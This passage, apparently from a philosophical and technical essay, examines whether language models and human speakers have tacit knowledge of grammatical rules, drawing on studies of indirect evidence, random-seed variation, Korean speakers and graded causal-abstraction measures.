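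The largest losses mostly occurred in patterns that the models had barely learned, so they are weak evidence about well-established rules. One exception was a pattern involving "only". The models got 82 per cent of these cases right, but their accuracy fell 42 points more than in the random comparison. Dai and colleagues also warn that influence functions may miss redundant evidence. If a thousand sentences provide the same evidence, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each may get a low score.

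### Gaps that depend on other gaps

Learning from indirect evidence sometimes fails. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, studied two constructions in which one gap makes another acceptable. The first is the parasitic gap. "I know which letter the clerk signed __ without reading __" is fine, but "I know which letter the clerk signed the form without reading __" is not. The phrase beginning with "without" is an island, which normally can't contain a gap, but the gap after "signed" makes the one after "reading" acceptable. The second is across-the-board movement, where a displaced phrase belongs to both halves of a pair of clauses. "I know who the lion chased __ and the tiger bit __" is fine, but filling the first gap with "the keeper" makes it unacceptable.

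Lan and colleagues tested seven models trained on the equivalent of anywhere from ten months of a child's linguistic experience to many human lifetimes. Models that did well on simple questions did not adequately reproduce human judgements about these two constructions. A mechanism that expects exactly one gap for each filler would fail in this way, but the result doesn't show that the models have one.

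The researchers then retrained one model on text with added examples of both constructions, and its performance improved considerably. They concluded that the original text probably explained the earlier poor performance, which supports the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. The argument is that people know more about their language than the sentences they hear would justify, so they must be born with some of that knowledge. Lan and colleagues call their support for it tentative, partly because nobody knows what biases these models bring to learning.

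Newer models seem to do better. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 judged English parasitic gaps almost perfectly and did well on Norwegian ones. That weakens any claim that language models can't learn the construction, but it shows little about whether they can learn it from indirect evidence. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training text, which may include many examples, some of them in linguists' discussions of parasitic gaps.

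The improvement after retraining is also hard to interpret in Davies's terms. The added examples might have extended the model's existing mechanism for displaced phrases to a new case, or taught it a separate mechanism for each new construction. Researchers could tell which happened by ablating the components that handle simple questions and testing whether the model still gets parasitic gaps right.

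### "Let alone": form without meaning

A model can also learn one part of a construction from indirect evidence and miss another. In "I couldn't lift the blue crate, let alone the red crate", "let alone" implies that the red crate is heavier. It also has grammatical restrictions that "and" lacks. It usually needs a negative, it can't join two full clauses, and it can't appear in a cleft such as "It is the blue crate let alone the red crate that I couldn't lift".

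Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Let Alone*, trained models on about 100 million words, in which "let alone" occurred fewer than 300 times. To test the grammatical restrictions, they checked whether breaking one lowered the model's score more for "let alone" than for "and". To test the meaning, they checked whether the model gave a higher probability to a next sentence that described the red crate as heavier. An answer counted only if the model was also right with the colours swapped, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

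| Training text | Needs a negative | Can't join full clauses | Can't appear in a cleft | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.6% | 88.1% | 96.5% | 4.9% |
| No "let alone", "much less", "never mind" or "not to mention" | 91.9% | 97.6% | 93.7% | 9.3% |
| Also no "more than" or "less than" | 84.9% | 92.1% | 88.9% | 11.2% |
| No sentences with "let" | 71.8% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| No sentences with "alone" | 85.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
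| No sentences with either word | 62.9% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 6.4% |

The models learned the restrictions even when trained without "let alone" or its closest relatives. But they never learned the meaning, and gave right and wrong continuations similar scores. The much larger GPT-4.1 got 94 per cent of the meaning questions right when asked directly, so the questions were answerable.

The split between form and meaning matters because the axioms Evans discussed specify what expressions mean. A model with one state that governs where "let alone" can appear may satisfy Davies's condition for a grammatical rule, yet have nothing that corresponds to an axiom for the phrase's meaning. Scivetti and colleagues say that human learners don't show this split, but they didn't test any people.

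The last three rows suggest that the models relied on what they had learned about the words "let" and "alone" in other contexts, which would be an analogy between words instead of a general rule about comparisons. Another possible explanation is that a model trained without "let" has no trained representation of it, and may handle any sentence containing it badly. The relatively high score for the negative in the last row, 62.9 per cent, needs a different explanation, since a model trained without either word can't have learned anything about the phrase. The researchers suggest that "and" may be slightly less likely in negative sentences, where English often uses "or". If so, part of the score reflects a heuristic about "and".

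### A rule, a family of constructions or an analogy between words

When a model handles a construction it has never read, it must be using something it learned from other sentences. This could be a single rule, such as one that lets English treat any plural quantity as a unit. It could be a family of similar constructions, where each supports its neighbours but no single state is involved in all of them. Or the model could be transferring what it knows about particular words, such as "days". Misra and Mahowald accept that their results are consistent with theories that link separate constructions and also with theories that derive rare constructions from frequent ones.

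Training on filtered data can't show whether a model uses the same mechanism for "a few days" and "a beautiful five days", because the model might use the first to learn the second and still end up with a separate mechanism for each. Testing this requires intervening on the trained model.

Revision would be one such test. Suppose that researchers take a model trained without "a beautiful five days" and invent an article, "ka". They retrain the model on phrases such as "ka few days" and "ka few miles", along with ordinary phrases such as "a ball", so that it learns to use the new article only with plural quantities. They then test whether it also prefers "ka" to "a" in phrases they left out of the retraining:

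| What the model has | "a dozen plums" | "a beautiful five days" | "a whopping ninety senators" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for quantities | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| A family of constructions | Changes | Changes slightly | Changes slightly |
| An analogy between words | Stays the same | Changes | Stays the same |

The prediction for the family assumes that "a dozen plums" is closer to "a few days" than the other two are. The third prediction depends on the word "days", which appears in the retraining sentences but in only one of the test phrases.

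Retraining might create a connection that the model didn't have before, so an interchange intervention would be a useful second test. Boguraev and colleagues moved a single feature between sentences to show that common and rare filler-gap constructions share a mechanism, but their models had read all of the constructions. Researchers could use the same method on a model trained without the rare construction. They would learn a direction from pairs such as "a few", which leads to "days", and "a long", which leads to "day", and then swap its value between "a beautiful five" and "a beautiful". If the expected noun changes between singular and plural, the model processes the unseen construction using a state it developed for the familiar one. They would also need to try the direction on phrases without "a", such as "these five" and "this long". If it works equally well there, it may encode only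 that a plural noun comes next, and not how English treats quantities.

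## Variation between training runs and between speakers

When a model's training text leaves a grammatical question open, chance can affect which answer the model learns. Two models with the same architecture and training text can agree on almost every ordinary sentence and still differ on the sentences that the text doesn't settle. Some linguists have found similar differences between people who grew up speaking the same language. One model's or speaker's tacit knowledge may therefore be a poor guide to another's.

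### What differs between two runs

Before training begins, a program sets every parameter to a random value and shuffles the training text. The values and the order both depend on a number called the seed, so runs with different seeds start from different parameters and process the same documents in a different order. Each training step adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error on the latest batch of text. The size and direction of the adjustment depend on the current parameters, so small early differences can grow.

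Every run is trained to predict the training text, so the finished models usually do about equally well on new text of the same kind. But if the subject is always the first noun in the training sentences, a rule that makes the verb agree with its subject and a heuristic that makes it agree with the first noun fit those sentences equally well, so one run may learn the rule while another learns the heuristic. The architecture may make one of them easier to learn. If it doesn't, which one a run learns depends on the random seed.

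### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured the effect of the seed on judging whether one sentence follows from another, the kind of task that Bhaskar and colleagues later studied. They added a small classifier to the published BERT model and trained 100 copies on MNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. The copies differed only in the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

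Every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on new pairs from the same collection. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the pairs.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that linguists designed to expose three heuristics. Every copy scored at least 93 per cent on the pairs for which a heuristic gives the right answer. The table shows the scores on the pairs for which a heuristic fails, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

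| Heuristic | What it assumes | A mistake it leads to | Lowest and highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A sentence implies any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 5–55% | 28% |
| Subsequence | A sentence implies any unbroken string of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 1–14% | 5% |
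| Constituent | A sentence implies every complete clause inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 3–24% | 13% |

Scores varied most on the lexical overlap pairs, where the seed affected some constructions much more than others. When the second sentence only swapped subject and object, scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. On passives like the one in the table, no copy scored above 4 per cent.

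The BERT model that Bhaskar and colleagues analysed scored 86.7 per cent on swapped subjects and objects, better than any of these hundred. The two groups may have trained their models differently. Still, the heads might be arranged differently in the copies that scored near zero.

Some evidence suggests that the good and bad copies had learned different kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies that did relatively well on lexical overlap lay in a different basin from those that failed. A basin is a region of parameter settings with low error, separated from other basins by settings with higher error.

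All hundred copies started with the same parameters from BERT's original training, and only the later training, called fine-tuning, varied. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the copies would have differed more if each had come from its own BERT. The experiment also doesn't show whether the copies that performed poorly lacked the distinction between subject and object or merely failed to use it. Since they all started from the same BERT, they may all have had it before fine-tuning.

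### Repeating the whole of training

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, nine more times each, giving ten runs of every size including the originals. Michaelov and Arnett used these runs to track agreement heuristics.

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was consistent from run to run. Only two of the fifty runs stood out, both of them at the largest size, and their training error had jumped suddenly. But runs with the same overall accuracy often answered individual questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa:

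κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which two runs agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. After about 10,000 training steps, kappa was around 0.5. If a test has four options per question and the runs choose each option equally often, *p*ₑ is 0.25, and a kappa of 0.5 means two runs agree on 62.5 per cent of the questions. The tests were mostly about science and everyday reasoning, and small models get many of these questions wrong, so the runs may have differed mainly in their mistakes.

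Van der Wal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recover grammatical information such as parts of speech from the models' activations. The probes did about equally well in every run, and the information appeared at about the same stage of training. But none of the measures compared one run's activations directly with another's. A probe shows only that the information is present, so two runs with similar probe results could still use it in different ways.

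Grammar scores seem to depend little on the random seed. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds in 3,264 conditions (34 grammatical phenomena in 96 configurations each). It converts accuracy into a learning score between 0 and 1 and measures the gap between the best and worst seeds. The median gap was 0.02, or about one percentage point of accuracy for a model well above chance. In a tenth of the conditions, however, the gap was more than 0.16, or about eight points.

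### Runs that settle on different rules

These averages cover many sentences for which the training text determines the right answer. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) created a case where the training text leaves the answer open. They trained small transformers to form questions from statements in a simplified English with a vocabulary of 72 items. For example, the models had to turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

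A model can turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, which Qin and colleagues call the linear rule. It can also move the auxiliary of the main clause, as English requires, which they call the hierarchical rule. Every question in the training data was consistent with both rules. The rules differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the hierarchical rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

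The training data also contained statements that the model only had to copy. Qin and colleagues varied these to provide indirect evidence about sentence structure without showing the model how to form the critical questions. They trained 50 models on each version of the data, each with a different random seed, and all the models formed ordinary questions perfectly. No model learned the hierarchical rule when none of the copied statements had a relative clause inside the subject, but most did when all of them had one.

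With a mixture of statements, the outcome depended on the random seed. Some runs settled on the linear rule and got 0 per cent of the critical questions right, some settled on the hierarchical rule and got 100 per cent, and the rest never settled. Qin and colleagues measured this instability by checking accuracy every 2,000 training steps and averaging the size of the changes. A run that alternates between 20 and 80 per cent has an instability of 60 points, and a run that stays at 0 or at 100 has none.

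The results also depended on how many different sentence structures the copied statements had. With fewer than five, the models applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen but couldn't extend it to new ones. With five to twenty, many runs were unstable. With fifty or more, the models reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

A run that scores 0 per cent on the critical questions still has a rule, because it consistently moves the first auxiliary. It may well have a single state that helps to produce every question it forms. If so, it satisfies Davies's condition for the linear rule, just as a run at 100 per cent may satisfy it for the hierarchical rule. An unstable run is harder to classify, because the best description of its knowledge may change from one checkpoint to the next.

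Qin and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to larger models, since ordinary text contains far more varied evidence than their data. But ordinary text still leaves some questions about grammar open, and the random seed could matter for those.

### Whether similar runs share mechanisms

Two training runs could also produce models that give the same answers to every question but use different mechanisms. One model might have a single attention head for subject-verb agreement, while the other has separate heads for near and distant subjects.

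Mechanisms are difficult to compare between training runs because chance determines which head ends up with which function. The heads in a layer are interchangeable before training. Head 13.7 handles agreement in Pythia-1B, and to compare it with a second run of the same model, researchers have to find out whether any head in that run does the same thing.

Timing is easier to compare. Van der Wal and colleagues summarise *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), by Tigges and colleagues, as showing that several kinds of circuit, including the name movers from the "Mary" task, appear in Pythia models of all sizes after roughly 2 to 10 billion tokens of training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that heads which seem to help with ambiguous words developed similarly in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M. These comparisons suggest that different runs may develop similar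 parts, but two models that acquire name movers at the same stage may still differ in how many they have and which sentences each name mover handles.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four seeds of a small model more directly. It maps how strongly each attention head responds to different kinds of token. The overall shape of the map was very similar in all four seeds, but the finer patterns, on which Evans's criterion depends, differed for reasons the paper didn't investigate.

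Two training runs may appear to have different circuits because of the search used to find them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches of a single model selected different connections. Researchers who compare two runs therefore need to know how much two searches of the same run differ. They could then test each run separately on near and distant subjects to see whether some runs have a common factor that others lack.

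### Korean speakers and the position of the verb

The language children hear also leaves some questions about its grammar open. In Korean, the verb comes at the end of the sentence, and linguists disagree about whether it stays low in the sentence's structure or moves to a higher position. Since it comes last either way, a child can't tell from word order which analysis is right.

The two analyses predict different meanings for some Korean sentences. The Korean word for "not" attaches to the verb and moves with it. If the verb moves above the object, "Cookie Monster didn't eat every cookie" can mean that he ate some of the cookies but not all. If the verb stays below the object, the sentence can only mean that he ate none.

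In 2007, Han, Lidz and Musolino showed Korean speakers a scene in which Cookie Monster ate two of three cookies, and asked whether a negative sentence about it was true. *Grammar Selection in the Absence of Evidence* (2013), a later manuscript from the same project, reports that speakers accepted such sentences 37 per cent of the time with one form of negation and 46 per cent with the other. Most individuals either nearly always accepted them or nearly always rejected them. The researchers concluded that Korean speakers have one of two grammars, and that each child chooses one at random because there is too little evidence to decide between them. The two grammars are close to the pair that Quine imagined, since they generate the same strings of words, but speakers' judgements about meaning can distinguish them.

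Each person might instead have both grammars and, within a session, stick with whichever came to mind first. To test this, the researchers questioned 26 adults twice, a month apart. Most answered the same way both times, which makes this explanation unlikely.

The manuscript also compared the two forms of negation. In one, "not" comes before the verb, and in the other, it comes after the verb and needs an extra verb meaning "do". The position of the verb should affect meaning in the same way in both, so speakers who accept the "not all" meaning with one form should accept it with the other. The results matched this prediction. Answers for one form accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in answers for the other among 22 children aged four and five, and for 67 per cent among 21 of their mothers.

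Variation between speakers can provide useful evidence for a causal common factor without injury or retraining. If speakers differ in one state, their responses should differ in every construction that depends on it. Researchers could apply the same test to language models by checking whether the training runs that do well on gaps in questions also do well on gaps in clefts.

The children's answers had no detectable relation to their mothers'. Han, Musolino and Lidz argued in 2016 that this independence, together with the split among speakers, shows that children contribute something of their own to the grammar they acquire. Piantadosi and Kidd, in *Endogenous or exogenous?*, objected that correlations are unreliable in such small samples, and that children who choose at random provide no evidence of built-in knowledge. They added that peers, siblings and the media also influence children.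 Part of the dispute is over the word "endogenous". Han and colleagues used it for anything internal to the child, while Piantadosi and Kidd took it to mean genetically specified, according to the CoLa Reading Group blog (2017).

Where the difference comes from doesn't matter for tacit knowledge, because Davies's condition concerns the speaker's present states. Piantadosi and Kidd also raise a more important objection, that differences in memory, attention or motivation might explain the answers, in which case speakers could have the same grammar after all. A 2007 result counts against this explanation, because only 4 to 19 per cent of people accepted "Every horse didn't jump over the fence" when two of three horses had jumped, as both grammars predict. So general leniency is unlikely to explain why people accepted the cookie sentences. But the result isn't conclusive, because different people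 judged the two kinds of sentence.

### Native speakers who misread passives

McCoy and colleagues contrasted their copies of BERT with people, who they said tend to reach similar generalisations from very different experience. The linguist Ewa Dabrowska disputes this. Her 2012 review, *Different speakers, different grammars*, covered studies of word endings, passives, quantifiers and complex sentences, and concluded that adult native speakers of a language don't all share one mental grammar.

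Dabrowska and Street (2006), in *Individual differences in language attainment*, argued that proficiency depends on experience. Passives that name the doer, such as "The sailor was chased by the cook", occur mainly in writing, so people with more education have usually met more of them. Street and Dabrowska (2010), in *More individual differences in language attainment*, asked speakers with high and low academic attainment to choose the picture that matched a sentence, and found considerable differences between the groups. The test included passives and sentences with quantifiers, such as "Every basket has a dog in it", which somebody might confuse with "Every dog is in a basket".

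One objection is that the mistakes may not reflect gaps in grammatical knowledge. A speaker who knows the passive can still choose the wrong picture by taking the first noun as the doer, and people with less schooling may be less used to such tests. Education also correlates with many things besides reading.

A second experiment partly addresses these worries by giving one group of participants a short training session on passives and another group a session on quantifiers. *More individual differences in language attainment* reports that each group improved dramatically on the construction it had practised, and that the improvement lasted. This is the result to expect if lack of experience caused the mistakes, but training could also have helped people apply a rule they already had. A better test would train people on passives with a few verbs, then test them on passives with other verbs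 and on related forms they hadn't practised, such as "the sailor chased by the cook". Rapid improvement on all of these would suggest that one state underlies them all, though it wouldn't show whether that state was new.

Different scores are therefore not enough to support Dabrowska's claim that speakers have different grammars. The Korean case is stronger evidence for such differences, because speakers were consistent over time and across two constructions, and each group's answers fit a specific grammar. Street and Dabrowska's findings still weaken the assumption that all native speakers know the same rules.

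### From one run to an architecture

Davies's condition applies to individuals, since it requires a state that causes that individual's responses. The claim that a model has tacit knowledge of agreement is therefore about one set of trained parameters. To claim that an architecture learns agreement, one needs evidence about the distribution of outcomes over many runs, because the claim is about what training tends to produce.

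A few successes reveal little about how common a mechanism is across training runs, as the table shows. For each number of runs examined, it gives the smallest share of all runs that could have the mechanism while still leaving at least a 5% chance of finding it in every run examined.

| Runs examined, all with the mechanism | Smallest share of runs consistent with this |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
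| 10 | 74% |
| 50 | 94% |

Much of the evidence about grammatical mechanisms comes from single training runs. Agreement head 13.7 and the three heads for displaced phrases were found in one run of Pythia-1B, and *PolyPythias* includes no other runs of models that large. Similar findings in models of other sizes make it less likely that the mechanisms are accidents of a single seed, but they don't show how common the mechanisms are.

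How many runs a researcher needs depends on the argument. One successful run is enough to show that an architecture can learn a rule from a given text. A single failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because if a fifth of runs learn the rule, a researcher who trains one model has an 80% chance of seeing it fail. An unlucky seed is therefore a particular risk for arguments that children must have innate knowledge because a language model failed to learn a construction.

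An average over runs can also fail to describe any single run. If half of Qin and colleagues' runs follow the hierarchical rule and half the linear one, their average score on the critical questions is 50 per cent, although no run is guessing or half knows the hierarchical rule. Similarly, the Korean mothers accepted the "not all" meaning about 40 per cent of the time, but most of them gave nearly the same answer every time. It would be false to say that all Korean speakers move the verb, or that they all leave it low.

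## Ways of making tacit knowledge a matter of degree

The mechanisms that researchers have found in language models rarely fit a grammatical rule exactly. In the model trained on 100 million words, for example, a direction learned from topicalisation had 74 per cent of the full effect on questions. On a strict reading of Davies's condition, such a model either meets it or doesn't. Given figures like 74 per cent, one could instead say that the model knows the rule to some degree. That degree could measure several different things, though, and a model that scores well on one may score badly on another.

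### Four quantities that can vary

Suppose researchers have found a state that seems to link fillers to gaps. They could measure four things about it:

- Coverage is the share of the rule's cases in which the state helps to produce the response.
- Causal share is how much of the response comes from the state in those cases. Researchers could measure it as the state's part of the right word's lead over the wrong one, in logits.
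- Specificity is the proportion of the state's total effect on the model's output that falls within the rule's cases.
- Robustness is the proportion of the lead that remains when researchers remove the state, averaged over all the rule's cases.

Two invented networks show how these can conflict. Both handle all five constructions in the table correctly, with a lead of 1 each time. In the broad network, the state contributes to every construction, but other components supply most of the lead and partly make up for the state when it is missing. In the narrow network, the state supplies nearly all of the lead in questions and relative clauses but none in clefts and topicalisation, which have their own mechanisms.

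| Construction | Broad network: lead from the state | Broad network: lead without the state | Narrow network: lead from the state | Narrow network: lead without the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Main question | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Relative clause | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cleft | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Topicalisation | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose also that the state in the broad network contributes a total of 3 logits to other tasks, such as subject-verb agreement, while the state in the narrow network contributes only 0.3. The scores are then:

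| Measure | Broad network | Narrow network |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 60% |
| Causal share | 40% | 90% |
| Specificity | 40% | 90% |
| Robustness | 80% | 46% |

Any overall score depends on how we weight the measures. A plain average puts the narrow network ahead, by 71.5 per cent to 65, but if coverage counts double, the broad network leads by 72 to 69.2.

A single measure, such as coverage, can give different figures depending on what we count. The narrow network covers three of the five constructions, or 60 per cent. But those three accounted for 894 of the 920 examples of the five constructions in the web text that Boguraev and colleagues searched, so the network covers 97 per cent if we count sentences.

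Coverage comes closest to Davies's condition, which requires a state that helps to cause every response. The broad network meets the condition, even though its state supplies less than half of the lead. A network whose state supplied a thousandth of the lead would also meet it, which suggests that the condition needs some minimum causal share. Specificity matters less, because one state can be a common factor for several rules. Very low specificity may still mean that the state is a general support, like the nutrient supply in Davies's grid of memory cells. Robustness has the least to do with the condition, since a listiform speaker with two copies of every entry would be very robust without meeting it.

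### Measuring an imperfect fit

Computer scientists have a formal way to compare a theory with a system that may follow it only roughly. It starts from causal abstraction, a relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this relation to explain what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. A map translates the states of the system, here a network, into the states of the theory. Researchers can then predict the effect of an intervention in two ways:

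1. They intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the result into the theory's terms.
2. They translate the intervention itself into the theory's terms and work out the result from the theory.

If the two results always agree, the theory is an exact abstraction of the network. This resembles Davies's requirement that causes in the speaker mirror derivations in the theory. But to apply the idea to a theory of meaning, we would first have to treat the derivations as steps in a computation.

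Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, relaxed the requirement, because they thought that abstract models in science generally fit only approximately. One of their examples is a climate model that replaces detailed maps of wind and sea temperature in the Pacific with two variables. They measured the misfit by:

*d* = max distance(τ(*L*(*u*, *i*)), *H*(*u*′, *i*′))

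Here *L*(*u*, *i*) is the state of the detailed model, in our case the network, after intervention *i* on input *u*. The map τ translates that state into the theory's terms, and *H*(*u*′, *i*′) is the theory's result for the translated input and intervention. The maximum is over all the inputs and interventions under consideration, so *d* is the largest disagreement between the translated state and the theory's result. If *d* is at most some number α, the theory is an approximate abstraction to within α, and an α of 0 means the fit is exact.

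Taking the largest disagreement can make the measure as strict as Davies's condition. Suppose the distance is 0 when the network and the theory give the same verb and 1 when they differ. A network that departs from the agreement rule on one input in a million then has a *d* of 1, the same as a network that always departs from it. Beckers and colleagues also defined versions that average the distance over inputs or give the probability that it exceeds a chosen size. The first network is almost a perfect fit by the averaged version.

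They argued that averaging is reasonable because abstractions are often meant to leave out rare cases. Someone who sets a room to 70°F, for example, doesn't consider reaching that average by making one corner very hot and the rest freezing. But they let the researcher choose the distance measure, since people care about different errors. Their definitions therefore make "approximately" precise without settling which departures from a rule matter.

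Interpretability researchers often use a simpler measure of the same kind, interchange-intervention accuracy:

accuracy = interventions with matching outputs / interventions tested

For agreement, the theory predicts that the verb will match the number of whichever subject researchers insert. If this is right for 90 of 100 pairs of sentences, the accuracy is 90 per cent. But when the two subjects have the same number, the model gives the predicted verb even if the intervention does nothing. If half the pairs are like this, a state that has no effect on the verb scores 50 per cent.

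A score between these extremes is hard to interpret. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, and tested several theories of how it did so. They could locate each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In between, the theory that the model first adds the first two numbers did better than theories that start with another pair, but was only partly accurate. They inferred that these layers represent different quantities for different inputs, and proposed combined theories that assign each input to the simple theory that describes it best.

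They also found a trade-off between how accurate a theory is and how much it explains. The theory that a layer holds the total was perfectly accurate at every layer, because it makes no claim about how the model reaches the total. High accuracy may therefore reflect how little a theory claims.

### Five verdicts on an imperfect fit

There are at least five ways to describe a network that fits a rule imperfectly. The table applies them to a single rule for all five constructions.

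| Position | Broad network | Narrow network |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge is graded | Full coverage, modest causal share | Partial coverage, large causal share |
| Tacit knowledge is all-or-nothing, with a threshold (here, 90 per cent of constructions) | Knows the rule | Doesn't know the rule |
| The network exactly satisfies a messier theory | Knows the rule, alongside other mechanisms | Knows one rule for questions and relative clauses, and one each for clefts and topicalisation |
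| There is no fact of the matter | No answer | No answer |
| There is no tacit knowledge without an exact fit | Knows the rule only if a modest causal share is enough | Doesn't know the rule |

The graded view matches how researchers report their results. The two networks show that it can't rank every pair of systems, but it doesn't have to. One person can be healthier than another in every respect, while a third has a stronger heart but worse eyesight than either. Similarly, a network that does better on every relevant measure knows the rule better, but when each network does better on some measures, we can only compare them one measure at a time.

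A threshold restores yes-or-no answers. Its exact position would be somewhat arbitrary, but this matters little, since "bald" in Evans's toy language has no sharp boundary either, and John may still be clearly bald. A more serious problem is that a threshold can hide differences that matter. A speaker who tacitly knows the twenty-axiom theory has a causal common factor for twenty of the axioms in the twenty-one-axiom theory, or just over 95 per cent of them. With a threshold of 95 per cent, this speaker would count as knowing both theories, although Davies argued that people who know one would revise their understanding differently from people who know the other.

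The messier theory describes the narrow network best, because it specifies which constructions should change together. But exactness is easy to get if we can keep adding axioms until we have a list with one for each sentence. Sometimes extra axioms don't help either. In the invented network with eight units for the predicate *F*, the effect of retraining on "Fa" faded gradually across the other sentences, which neither a single axiom for *F* nor a list predicts. We could describe the network with an axiom for each unit, but an axiom that supplies a quarter of the support for "bald" doesn't belong in a theory of what *F* means.

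The claim that there is no fact of the matter is plausible if it is only about the word "knows". Two researchers could agree on every result and still disagree about whether the narrow network knows the rule, and no further experiment would settle the question. It doesn't follow that the network's causal structure is indeterminate, since retraining the network on questions either changes how it handles clefts or doesn't.

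Requiring an exact fit for tacit knowledge is consistent, but it discards useful information. It groups the narrow network with a listiform speaker, although revising the network's shared state would change three constructions at once. It would also deny tacit knowledge to people if their mechanisms turned out to be no tidier than the network's.

### A simple theory or an exact one

For the narrow network, we have to choose between one rule that fits imperfectly and three rules that fit exactly. This raises Davies's question whether a small difference between theories matters, but in his case each theory fit a different speaker, so a speaker's causal structure could decide between them. Here both theories describe the same network, and we have to decide how much added accuracy justifies an extra axiom.

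Suppose researchers carry out 100 interventions, mostly on the common constructions. The single rule predicts 92 of the results, and the theory with three rules predicts them all. If each of the two additional rules counts as much as three failed predictions, the theory with three rules is better, with a penalty of 6 against 8 for the single rule. If each counts as much as five, the single rule is better, with a penalty of 8 against 10. Nothing in the network determines how many failed predictions an additional rule should count as.

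A less arbitrary test is to choose the version of each theory that best fits some interventions, then compare the two theories' predictions for others. If clefts have a mechanism of their own, the theory with three rules should also predict what happens to new clefts. If the eight failures came from odd wording, the additional rules won't improve predictions for new sentences. Geiger and colleagues similarly recommend approaching questions about implementation through generalisation and prediction.

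The simple theory may remain useful even if it loses this comparison. Beckers and colleagues give the example of the ideal gas law, which is inaccurate for real gases but extremely helpful for controlling them. A linguist could likewise state one rule for all displaced phrases while accepting that clefts work differently in this network. But the linguist would then be using the rule for convenience, which doesn't satisfy Davies's condition because that condition is about causes.

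### Knowing how, and knowing in part

A similar dispute about practical knowledge shows which kinds of imperfection we can explain without degrees. Philosophers generally hold that knowledge of facts doesn't come in degrees. *Know-How and Gradability* (Pavese 2017) quotes a passage that uses the example of Sussex being an English county, which a person either knows or doesn't know. Yet people say that somebody partly knows how to do something, or knows how to do it better than a friend does. This is a problem for intellectualism, the view that knowing how to do something consists in knowing facts.

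Pavese defends intellectualism by arguing that talk of degrees is a superficial feature of language and is compatible with an all-or-nothing underlying state. For example, a cook who partly knows how to make a soufflé might fully know some of the relevant facts and not know others at all.

The messier theory treats the narrow network the same way. The network seems to know one rule partly, but it fully knows a narrower rule. This works for coverage, but not for causal share. The state in the broad network takes part in every construction and supplies 40 per cent of the lead, and we can't describe that by dividing the rule into parts the network knows and parts it doesn't.

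Piñeros Glasscock argues in *The Puzzle of Learning by Doing and the Gradability of Knowledge-How* that know-how comes in degrees. We learn to cook by cooking, but to cook we seem to need the knowledge we are trying to acquire. If know-how comes in degrees, a beginner can have a little of it and gain more through practice. However, this puzzle gives us no reason to think that a language model's tacit knowledge comes in degrees. Training adjusts the model's parameters however bad its predictions are, so the model needs no knowledge to start learning.

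A more general objection to degrees is that a system can come close to meeting a criterion for knowledge without having any of the knowledge. Someone who types nine of a password's ten characters correctly gets no access to the account. But other criteria, such as the one for baldness, do allow degrees, so the objection depends on whether tacit knowledge is more like account access or more like baldness.

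Whether tacit knowledge comes in degrees depends on the purpose of attributing it. Evans and Davies attributed it to explain why certain responses change together, and such an explanation can cover more or fewer responses. For example, revising the shared state changes five constructions in the broad network and three in the narrow one.

The objection is stronger if "knowledge" has its ordinary meaning. Budding notes that knowledge is often associated with justified true belief. To know the capital of France, for example, a person needs concepts of France and of a capital. A state with no such content doesn't acquire it by covering more sentences. It is therefore safer to treat the four measures as degrees of causal structure and leave open whether they are degrees of knowledge.

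Getting more answers right wouldn't give a system a higher degree of tacit knowledge. Following Davies, Budding places tacit knowledge between explicitly storing a rule and merely conforming to it, but these three relations to a rule differ in kind, not degree. A network that labels every picture of a cat or a dog correctly may conform perfectly both to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils, and its answers don't show which of the two, if either, it tacitly knows.

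### Alignments that fit any theory

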